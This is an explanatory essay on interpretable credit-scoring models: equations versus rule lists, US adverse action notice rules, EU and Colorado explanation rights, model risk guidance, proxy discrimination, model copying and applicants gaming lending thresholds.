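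Supporters of complex models should concede the argument if compact models matched well-tuned ensembles and foundation models, and any extra profit from the complex models was too small to cover their extra costs. The comparison would have to use the full records of several large lenders, from later years than the training data. Public benchmarks can't provide this evidence. Rudin has proposed that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task, which would help to provide it.

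### How benchmarks can mislead

Benchmarks usually lack outcomes for refused applicants. Baesens and colleagues list reject inference, the attempt to fill in those outcomes, among the characteristic difficulties of default modelling. The gap can bias a benchmark against the older model. If a logistic scorecard has already screened out the applicants it scored as riskiest, it is less able to distinguish among the rest, so a challenger that uses different information looks better than it would on all applicants. But the challenger may also give erratic predictions for the kinds of applicants the lender has always refused, and a test on accepted borrowers wouldn't reveal this.

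Chen and colleagues say that the borrowers in the FICO data had already been screened as being at risk, by a rule that FICO didn't disclose. Rudin and colleagues find the good results on this difficult group encouraging for simple models elsewhere, but that doesn't follow, because a complex model might find more useful patterns in a population that ranges from very safe to very risky.

Borrowers and economic conditions also change. Koklev split four of his five datasets at random, so the training and test borrowers came from the same period. This could overstate the accuracy of a flexible model that picks up temporary patterns. Schwartz and colleagues instead trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on later ones, which is closer to what a lender does. But they kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the lender had written off, so the newest loans in the test had probably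 ended unusually early. Comparing models on a fixed dataset can also understate the benefits of transparency. Rudin recalls a project on New York's power grid in which algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, while analysts made larger gains by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

Small differences in accuracy are hard to measure when there are few defaults. Koklev's test set for the German credit data has 300 borrowers, of whom about 90 defaulted. An AUC of 0.78 on this sample has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than most of the gaps between logistic regression and XGBoost. Testing both models on the same borrowers makes the comparison more precise because some of the errors cancel out, but 90 defaulters may still not represent the whole market.

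AUC ignores calibration, but comparisons that account for it can also mislead. Kanziga and colleagues report that, on the Taiwanese data, their combination of a scorecard and boosted trees cut the Brier score by 23%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. But they trained the logistic regression on data weighted as if defaulters and repayers were equally common, which multiplies the predicted odds of default by about 3.5 when 22.1% of borrowers default. A true risk of 10% becomes a prediction of about 28%. They then recalibrated the combined model, so if the logistic regression kept its inflated probabilities, much of the improvement may come from the recalibration. A lender could correct the scorecard's probabilities in the same way without changing how it ranks borrowers or making it harder to read.

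## The reasons owed to a refused applicant

A lender may choose its model for accuracy, but in the United States it must also be able to give reasons when it refuses an applicant. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements the act. Under the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states specific reasons or tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons can't just be that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that her score was too low.

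Adverse action also includes closing a customer's account or refusing to raise a credit limit. It generally doesn't include declining a card payment at the point of sale, so a payment firm whose fraud classifier blocks a purchase usually doesn't have to give the cardholder reasons under Regulation B.

### What counts as a reason

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, has a parallel version of Regulation B with official comments. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name the real factor even if its connection with repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

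The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ana could easily guess what "time in job" means, but other factors are harder to interpret. On Poretschkin's manual scorecard, people can lose points for having no property loans or for having several, so a refused applicant who read "number of property loans" wouldn't know whether she had too many or too few.

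A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a bureau's credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered that score. According to the CFPB's comments, these factors don't replace the reasons for the lender's own decision.

### Choosing reasons from an equation

Comment 5 covers refusals based on a credit score. It describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons but requires neither. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

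For the invented lender's equation, the gap on each input is the coefficient times Ana's value minus the average, with the subtraction done first. A positive gap counts against her because it raises her predicted risk of default. The averages below are also invented.

| Input | Ana | Average, barely accepted | Gap in log-odds | Average, all applicants | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
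| Share of limit used | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Years in job | 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 1.81 | | 2.63 |

Ana's credit use is by far her biggest problem when she is compared with all applicants, but her missed payment is the biggest when she is compared with people who were barely accepted. People near the cutoff tend to use a lot of their credit limit, which is partly why they are near it, so Ana's credit use looks less unusual among them.

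The average barely accepted applicant is almost exactly at the cutoff, so the first set of gaps adds up to roughly the 1.79 by which Ana exceeds it, and shows how much each input separates her from approval. The second set explains why she is riskier than a typical applicant, and includes 0.84 of log-odds that she wouldn't need to make up to be approved. For an equation that only adds up its inputs, SHAP also gives the second set when the reference group is all applicants, because each input contributes the same amount regardless of which others are included.

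The lender may use either method. With only three inputs, it could list all three on the notice, and the baseline would affect only their order. On a scorecard with 15 inputs, where the notice has room for about four, the baseline could determine which factors the applicant hears about.

The gaps don't depend on the units of the inputs. If the lender recorded credit use in percentage points, the first gap would be 0.03 × 20, which is still 0.60. But overlapping inputs can change the ranking. If the equation counts the same missed payments from two credit bureaus, with a coefficient of 0.45 on each, the gap of 0.81 splits into two of about 0.41, and credit use ranks first even against the barely accepted applicants. The lender can avoid this by adding the gaps for related inputs before ranking them.

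The reasons can also change when other people's applications do. If next year's barely accepted applicants used 0.60 of their credit limit and had three years in the job, on average, they would be just as close to the cutoff as this year's. But Ana's gap on credit use would be 0.90 and would become her first reason, even though her file and the equation had not changed.

### Which comment covers a rule list

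Comment 8 covers automatic denials. A lender that refuses anyone with a particular negative factor, such as a bankruptcy or a bad history with that lender, must disclose that specific factor. Rule 1 in the invented lender's list works this way, since it refuses anyone with two or more missed payments. Rule 2 refuses Ana because of two facts together, and comment 8 may also cover this case because it refers to "one or more negative factors".

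But a rule list may also be a credit scoring system. The Federal Reserve Board's definition covers any system that judges creditworthiness "mechanically" from facts about the applicant and the loan, and it doesn't mention points or totals. To qualify as statistically sound, the system must come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants and serve the lender's legitimate business interests. The lender must also validate it by accepted statistical methods and periodically revalidate it. A list that CORELS learned from past borrowers could meet these conditions, but one that a credit manager wrote from experience would not, so Regulation B would class it as a judgmental system even if a computer applied it.

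The classification also affects which rules are legal. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, as long as it doesn't count being 62 or over against anyone. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess some other element of creditworthiness, or to favour an older applicant.

A learned rule list therefore seems to fall under both comments. Its decisions come from a credit scoring system, but the two methods in comment 5 need a score for each factor, which a rule list doesn't have. Comment 5 allows other methods, and the obvious one is to name the conditions of the rule that led to the refusal, which also satisfies comment 8. The CFPB's comments don't mention learned rules, so a court could read them differently. But it is hard to see how a lender could justify leaving out either of Ana's two conditions, since she would have been accepted if either had been false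 and the comments forbid lenders to omit a principal reason.

Not every rule list can supply reasons this easily. The invented lender could write the same policy as a list of acceptances:

1. If there are fewer than two missed payments and the applicant uses up to 0.80 of the limit, accept.
2. Otherwise, if there are fewer than two missed payments and the applicant has been in the job for at least three years, accept.
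3. Otherwise, refuse.

This list makes the same decisions as the original, but it refuses Ana by a default rule that has no conditions. "You met none of our rules for acceptance" is very close to the appeal to internal standards that Regulation B rejects. The lender would have to work out a sufficient reason for her refusal, which is still her credit use and her time in the job together. With a tree, the lender needs a similar check to avoid listing missed payments as a reason, because that test is on Ana's path but isn't needed to refuse her.

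The original list can also hide a second reason for refusal. Suppose an applicant has three missed payments, uses 0.90 of the limit and has been in his job for a few months. The lender refuses him under rule 1, and the notice gives missed payments as the reason. If he gets the missed payments removed from his file as errors and applies again, the lender refuses him under rule 2. With an unordered rule set, the lender would have seen that both rules applied and could have told him so the first time.

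Many lenders combine several stages, such as a score followed by a loan officer's review. Under comment 7, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If her score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

### Which reasons help Ana

Ana may want to improve her chances next time, or she may suspect that the lender made a mistake. The table shows how useful each answer is to her in each case.

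| Source of the reason | First reason | What happens if Ana changes only that |
|---|---|---|
| Equation, against barely accepted applicants | missed payments | refused even with none, at a risk of 38% |
| Equation, against all applicants | credit use | accepted if she uses 0.30 of her limit |
| Rule list | over 0.80 of the limit and under three years in the job | accepted at 0.80, or after another year in the job |

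Missed payments are the least useful answer for someone who wants to act. Ana can't undo the one she missed, and the lender would have refused her even without it. Credit use is more useful, but the size of the gap doesn't give her a target, because her risk would still be 25% if she cut her credit use to 0.40, the average of all applicants. The second baseline also picks something she can change partly by luck, since neither method takes into account what an applicant can change.

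The rule list gives the best answer if the lender includes the thresholds, but the law doesn't require this. A lender that disclosed only the minimum could write "share of credit limit used" and "time in job". Ana would then not see the exact thresholds, which are the main advantage of a readable rule.

An applicant who wants to contest the decision has more facts worth checking under the equation. If Ana's missed payment is an error, correcting it wouldn't reverse the equation's decision, but she would then need to cut her credit use only to 0.60. The missed payment made no difference under the rule list. But a small error can matter much more under the rule list. Suppose the bureau has an old credit limit on file, and Ana actually uses 0.78 of her limit. Once this was corrected, the rule list would accept her, while the equation would still refuse her, putting her risk at 51%.

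### The withdrawn circulars

Lenders with complex models may find it hard to say which factors were decisive. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB stated that they must give reasons anyway, even if they don't understand their own technology well enough to comply. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that lenders may not tick the closest reason on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if it isn't the true one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop.

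The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the act, the regulation and the official comments. The circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own. Another official comment, which the 2023 circular quotes, warns against "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". In the comment's example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

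The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. According to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, the final rule covers disparate impact (neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group), statements that discourage applicants, and special purpose credit programmes.

Lenders can no longer rely on the CFPB's view of how specific a reason has to be when the data are unusual. The examples about professions and shopping now show only how a regulator once read the law. But state attorneys general and other regulators also enforce federal consumer finance laws, and they could still take the same view.

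The circulars targeted complex algorithms, but a transparent model can run into the same problem. If a scorecard has a line for "spending pattern", the lender knows exactly how many points the applicant lost there but may still have no specific reason to give her.

### Explanations by changed inputs

European law requires more information about how an applicant's data affected the decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what information the firm had to provide.

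The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, summarises the judgment of 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22. A firm that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise or intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

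A notice that lists "credit use, missed payments, time in job" could satisfy Regulation B but would probably fall short here, because it doesn't explain how the lender used those facts. Sending Ana the equation would probably fall short too. Most of the specialists in the JPMorgan experiment couldn't judge the size of a change in risk from a logistic model's coefficients, so we can hardly expect a refused applicant to do it. Rule 2 comes closer to what the Court describes, as long as the lender shows Ana's own figures beside it.

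The lender can easily compute an explanation by changed inputs for either model. With the equation, it divides the distance to the cutoff by a coefficient. With the rule list, it looks for a condition of rule 2 that could have been false and checks that no other rule would then have refused the applicant. With a black box, it has to search by rerunning the model on altered data.

The lender still has to choose which changes to report. Under the equation, Ana could have been accepted with 0.30 of her limit in use, or with 0.60 and no missed payment, or with many other combinations. The rule list leaves only two simple options, 0.80 of the limit in use or three years in the job. To report the smaller change, the lender must still decide whether a tenth of a credit limit is less than a year at work.

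These statements explain a past decision and can be poor advice about the future. If only her time in the job changes, the equation implies that Ana would need about 18 more years there to be accepted. But if she waits a year and misses no more payments, she will have three years in the job and no missed payments in the last year. Her risk would then be 35%, and she would need to cut her credit use only to about 0.63. The rule list would accept her without any cut. By then the lender may have refitted its model, so neither result is certain to hold.

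A US lender couldn't safely choose its reasons only by looking for input changes that would have reversed the decision. A search for single changes would leave out Ana's missed payment, because removing it would not have reversed the equation's decision. Both methods in comment 5 rank the missed payment first or second, so the search's results might not count as substantially similar to theirs. The lender could still choose its reasons by one of those methods and then add to the notice a change that would have reversed the decision. A line such as "You would have been accepted if you had used 0.30 of your credit limit" would tell Ana much more than the name of the factor.

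### Colorado's rights to correction and review

From 1 January 2027, refused applicants in Colorado will also have a right to correct their data and, in many cases, to ask for a human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces an AI law that the state never implemented, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). The new law covers technology that computes a score, classification or other output from personal data, if the output materially influences a decision about lending or another listed service. It exempts calculators, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. It doesn't exempt models that are easy to understand, so it would cover both the lender's equation and a learned rule list.

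Under Colorado's amended AI law, a lender must describe a refusal in plain language within 30 days and explain what role the model played. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how she can find out more, including the types and sources of data used. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan. The law's text is slightly narrower, requiring the lender to disclose the types, categories and sources of data on request and to give instructions for requesting the data itself.

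A federal adverse action notice is enough only if it also meets Colorado's requirements. A list of principal reasons alone would not meet them, because it omits the model's role and the applicant's rights, but the lender may add a short statement covering both to the same notice. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, commented on the draft rules that even sending a separate Colorado notice with the federal one would require lenders to draft the disclosure and build it into their systems.

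Ana could ask the lender to correct the outdated credit limit in her file, but not the 60% risk, since the right to correction doesn't cover predictions or scores. She could also ask for a review by someone with the authority to overturn the refusal. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output, and not simply accept it. As in the apartment-pricing experiments, assessing the file before seeing the score may help the reviewer.

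The lender has to offer a review only where this is commercially reasonable. SIFMA (2026), a financial industry association, asked for permission to refuse reviews of high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials, as long as the notice clearly states which criteria led to the denial. A lender using a rule list could state those criteria in one sentence. A logistic regression equation sets a threshold only for the total score, so it is less clear which criteria the notice would state.

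Colorado has since adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they set out when a company may decline a review and also cover automated decisions about existing loans. Staney's article on hiring, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), dates the adoption to 19 November and quotes a rule that presumes a score or classification influenced the decision if the company looked at it before or while deciding. If the same presumption applies to lending, a bank couldn't avoid the law just by having a loan officer sign off on each score.

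California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but apply more narrowly. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they cover only systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement. But they give consumers access to both the output and the parameters behind it. For a logistic regression, that might mean the coefficients, which Ana would still have to turn into something she could use.

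Colorado's law does little for people whose payments are blocked, because it excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation first. Ana couldn't sue the lender under this law for a poor explanation, but she would keep her rights under other laws.

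## What supervisors examine and what disclosure costs the lender

A lender's validator and supervisor can see the whole model, its training data and whether past borrowers repaid, while Ana sees only her own refusal. Unlike her, they must judge whether the model works for everyone the lender will score.

### Checking coefficients and rules

A validator usually starts with the signs of the coefficients. More missed payments should raise the log-odds of default, and a negative coefficient needs an explanation, which may be an overlapping input or just the way the lender defined its inputs. The validator then refits the equation on other samples to see whether the coefficients hold. In this invented example, the lender counts missed payments from two credit bureaus and fits the equation separately to three years of loans:

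| Loans from | Missed payments, first bureau | Missed payments, second bureau | Sum of the two | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 2023 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.88 | −0.09 |
| 2024 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.91 | −0.03 |

The two bureau variables carry nearly the same information and the sum of their coefficients hardly moves, so the changes in the individual coefficients matter less than the change in the last column, from −0.09 to −0.03. If each estimate in that column has a standard error of 0.01, the change is about four times the standard error of the difference and is unlikely to be due to chance. Ben's ten years in his job would lower his log-odds by 0.9 under the 2023 equation and by only 0.3 under the next one.

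With a rule list, the validator counts how many past borrowers each rule decided and how many of them defaulted. These counts depend on the order of the rules. Suppose 250 past borrowers met the conditions of rule 2 and 100 of them defaulted, a rate of 40%. Fifty of the 250 had also missed two or more payments, so rule 1 decides their cases and rule 2 decides only the other 200. If 30 of those 50 defaulted, 70 of the remaining 200 did, a rate of 35%. If rule 1 were deleted, rule 2 would decide all 250 cases, even though its wording had not changed.

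The validator can test a threshold by comparing borrowers on either side of it. If new employees who use 0.75 to 0.80 of their limit default as often as those who use 0.80 to 0.85, the data don't support a threshold at exactly 0.80. The lender should then at least find out how many decisions would change if it moved the threshold.

Both kinds of model can also go out of date. A scoring system that qualifies as statistically sound under Regulation B needs periodic revalidation. The CFPB's official comments suggest comparing delinquency rates across score intervals, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble the ones used in the validation. Lenders often use the population stability index for the second check:

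index = sum over intervals of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

By convention, an index value below 0.10 means little has changed. Suppose rules 1, 2 and 3 used to decide 10%, 8% and 82% of applications and now decide 10%, 14% and 76%. The index is only 0.04, although rule 2 refuses 75% more people than before. With so few rules, the validator learns more from each rule's share than from the index.

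### When hundreds of clear rules are hard to understand

Many banks and payment firms monitor transactions with sets of rules, any one of which can raise an alert. Analysts add rules as they discover new kinds of fraud or money laundering. Suppose a payment firm has 300 rules, each of which flags 0.05% of payments on average, and together they flag 2%. If no payment triggered more than one rule, they would flag 15%, so the average flagged payment triggers 15 / 2 = 7.5 rules. The table shows three of the rules.

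| Rule | Payments flagged | Frauds among them | Flagged by no other rule | Frauds among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device and foreign IP address | 400 | 40 | 60 | 1 |
| Over £2,000 to a payee added today | 210 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Over £2,000 to a payee added in the last 24 hours | 260 | 27 | 50 | 2 |

If the firm deleted the first rule, it would miss only one fraud and spare its analysts 60 alerts, even though one in ten of the rule's alerts is a fraud. Each of the other two rules also looks almost worthless on its own, because the firm would miss at most two frauds if it deleted either one, but it could miss all 27 if it deleted both. Correlated inputs cause the same difficulty in a regression.

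With 300 rules, there are 44,850 pairs that could overlap, and larger groups can overlap too. The validator can replay last year's payments with some of the rules switched off and count the frauds that would have got through. This is a sensible test, but one would test a black box the same way, so being able to read each rule doesn't help much. The test works less well for money laundering because nobody reports the laundering that the rules missed, whereas a defrauded customer usually complains.

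### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that relies on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates from data. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, and it excludes deterministic rule-based processes only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use.

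Suppose a bank's written policy is to refuse anyone who has defaulted on an earlier loan from it. The rule always gives the same answer for the same facts and doesn't estimate anything, so it probably falls outside the guidance. A rule list learned by CORELS is just as deterministic when the bank applies it, but its rules come from the records of past borrowers. That gives the design a statistical basis, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

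The bank could still argue that three rules aren't "complex", or that "refuse" isn't a quantitative estimate. The first argument gets weaker as the list grows, and the second fails if the bank attaches a default rate to each rule. It is less clear how to treat a rule that a credit manager wrote after looking at a chart of default rates. Scorecards raise a similar question, because adding up the points is simple arithmetic but the points come from a regression.

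Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the old definition of a model didn't require complexity and that banks may now drop simple rule-based systems from their model inventories. A bank could potentially drop a set of 300 hand-written monitoring rules, although such a set is harder to understand as a whole than most scorecards. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and did not replace it. Under SR 26-2, they still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance's scope.

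For systems that do count as models, validation covers the soundness of the design, a comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and continued monitoring. The Federal Reserve names "interpretability measures" as one way to assess soundness, which may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. It doesn't define these measures or require a model to be transparent. A validator might use the sign checks on a regression, or the average number of conditions behind each decision in a rule list.

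The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that doesn't follow it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and announces a future request for information about banks' use of AI. However, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relays a report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve are asking banks hard questions about AI.

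### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must document them, check the data for bias, allow for human oversight and make the output clear enough for the lender to interpret. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit models.

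The act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. It would therefore probably cover the invented lender's rules if software had learned them, but not if a credit manager had written them, much as under SR 26-2. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat some uses of logistic regression as basic data processing and not AI, but they don't clearly settle whether a credit scorecard is one of them. A learned list of three rules could thus fall more clearly under the act than a regression with 15 inputs.

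*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper by staff of the French financial supervisor, describes a tension between the AI Act and older banking law. Banking law often protects customers by forbidding lenders to lend to them, while the AI Act focuses more on people who are wrongly excluded.

### Readable rules that discriminate

Leaving sex or race out of a model doesn't prevent discrimination if another input acts as a proxy that carries much of the same information. Chhun and colleagues consider this approach largely obsolete, because models trained on many correlated inputs can reconstruct the missing characteristic. Even a simple rule can contain a proxy. Rule 2 in the invented lender's list counts years in the current job, which may be lower for women who have returned to work after having children.

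Suppose 300 past borrowers met the conditions of rule 2:

| Borrowers under rule 2 | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Men | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Together | 300 | 69 | 23% |

The overall rate is above the lender's 20% cutoff, so a validator who looks only at the whole group would approve the rule. But the women's rate is well below the cutoff, and the lender refuses them because the rule treats their short tenure like the men's. This rule doesn't mention sex, unlike the fraud tally that used a sex indicator. A single coefficient on years in the job could hide the same problem. The rule's wording gives the validator an obvious input to investigate, but finding the problem takes data on the borrowers' sex. Regulation B generally bars lenders from using such data in credit decisions but allows them to use it to test themselves.

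A difference in refusal rates isn't always discrimination. If the women and the men both had a default rate of 23%, the rule would still refuse twice as many women, but it would be equally accurate for both. Chhun and colleagues explain that lenders can aim for equal outcomes, equal error rates or equally reliable decisions, but can't achieve all three when the groups' risks differ. For example, if 10% of one group and 20% of another will default, a model that refuses exactly those people makes no mistakes but refuses twice the share of the second group.

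In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a more specific warning from the Federal Reserve that a lender that judges applicants by their rental or job history may discriminate by proxy. This warning would apply directly to years in the job. Barr raised a similar concern in 2023, cautioning that data can be correlated with a protected group and lack a sufficient link to creditworthiness, Banking Dive reported.

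#### The narrower federal rule

Until 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if the lender didn't intend the harm. The lender could defend the practice if it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet as well. If total years in work predicted default as well as years in the current job, and using it meant refusing fewer women, the lender would have had trouble defending rule 2. Since many models can be about equally accurate, such alternatives may be fairly common.

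The CFPB removed the effects test in April 2026. Its official comments now prohibit neutral criteria only if they function as proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. A lender would violate this version of the regulation if it chose years in the job as a criterion in order to refuse women, but not if it learned rule 2 from data without ever thinking about women's careers.

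The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the consumer advocacy group NCLC. The CFPB mainly argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no language about effects. NCLC replies that the act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics resembles wording that the Supreme Court has read to cover effects in employment law. The Court has never decided whether this act covers effects. Fair-housing groups have sued to overturn the rule, but they didn't ask the court to suspend it. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that lenders must follow the new version unless the court sets it aside.

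Lenders still have reasons to look for unintended proxies. The Fair Housing Act allows effects-based discrimination claims over mortgages, and some state laws allow them over other loans. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement.

### Copying and trade secrets

Lenders may have commercial reasons to keep their models secret even when the models are easy to explain. A rival can copy a published rule, and can recover a logistic regression from the probabilities the lender discloses. If two applicants who differ only by one missed payment have risks of 10% and 21.5%, their log-odds differ by 0.90, which is the coefficient for missed payments. The invented equation has three coefficients and an intercept, so a rival could work out all of it from the exact risks of four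 suitably different applicants. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method to copy models from commercial online services.

Yes-or-no answers reveal less, but they can still expose a threshold. If the lender has an online eligibility checker, a rival can enter the details of a new employee with no missed payments and vary only the credit use. Halving the range each time would locate the 0.80 threshold to within 0.01 in seven tries.

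A rival that copies a lender's model avoids the cost of collecting years of default data, though the model may fit the rival's own applicants less well. Rivals can learn little from US refusal notices, and in the EU an authority or a court settles disputes over trade secrets. Supervisors can usually inspect the whole model, so secrecy mostly limits what applicants and rivals learn.

### Who can game a rule or an equation

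Applicants who know how a model works can change their inputs before they apply. Suppose Ana has a credit limit of £5,000 and owes £4,500.

| What Ana needs | Rule list | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of limit used | 0.80 | about 0.30 |
| Debt to repay before applying | £500 | about £3,000 |
| Or a higher limit with the same debt | £5,625 | about £15,000 |

The rule list is much easier for the applicant to game. She could borrow £500 from her brother for a week or ask her card company for a slightly higher limit, and her ability to repay would hardly change.

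For other applicants, the equation is easier to game. Someone with two missed payments and five years in the job who is using 0.40 of the same limit has a risk of 38%. Under Rule 1, the lender refuses this applicant whatever else changes. Under the equation, repaying £1,500 would bring credit use down to 0.10 and the risk to just under 20%. A threshold can be easy to cross for someone close to it, but an equation gives applicants more ways to get approved.

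*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game. The lender publishes its classifier, and applicants change their inputs if approval is worth the expense or effort to them. The lender can plan for this by being stricter. If everyone could easily lower their credit use by 0.10, the lender could lower the threshold in rule 2 from 0.80 to 0.70. But it would then refuse an applicant with a new job who uses 0.75 of their limit and doesn't know to reduce it before applying.

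A lender using an equation can also give less weight to inputs that are easy to manipulate, whereas a condition in a rule either applies or doesn't. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes models that account for how hard each input is to manipulate. In a large field experiment in Kenya, these models outperformed ones built by standard methods.

People also game the cutoff on a total score. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a bank that based its lending decisions on recorded facts and rewarded loan officers for volume. Officers re-entered applications several times to get them over the cutoff, and loans with more attempts were more likely to default. This is good evidence that hiding the model from applicants isn't enough to prevent gaming, but it doesn't show whether a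 published rule or a published equation would be gamed more.

#### When adjustment is good

A lender should want some adjustment. If Ana pays down her card from her savings and keeps her spending low, she may really become a safer borrower. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) study when a scoring method can encourage real improvement instead of gaming. They prove that if any reasonable method can encourage a particular kind of effort, a weighted sum of the inputs can too. This favours equations, but a lender would have to choose the weights for that purpose, and the weights that best predict default may encourage the wrong effort.

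Whether publishing a threshold benefits the lender depends on how many applicants become less likely to default. Suppose applicants under rule 2 have a default risk of 35%, and some of them reduce their credit use to 0.80 after the lender publishes the rule. Those who do so by borrowing from a relative still have a risk of 35%, while those who change their habits have a risk of 15%. At least three quarters of the group must have changed their habits for its average risk to be within the lender's 20% cutoff. The lender can check this later by comparing default rates among borrowers just below the threshold before and after publication.

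Publishing thresholds is harder to justify in fraud and money-laundering monitoring, where criminals can use them to avoid detection. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and because this threshold is public, some people split their deposits to stay below it. Congress made splitting deposits to avoid the report a crime, and banks use additional rules with secret thresholds to detect it.
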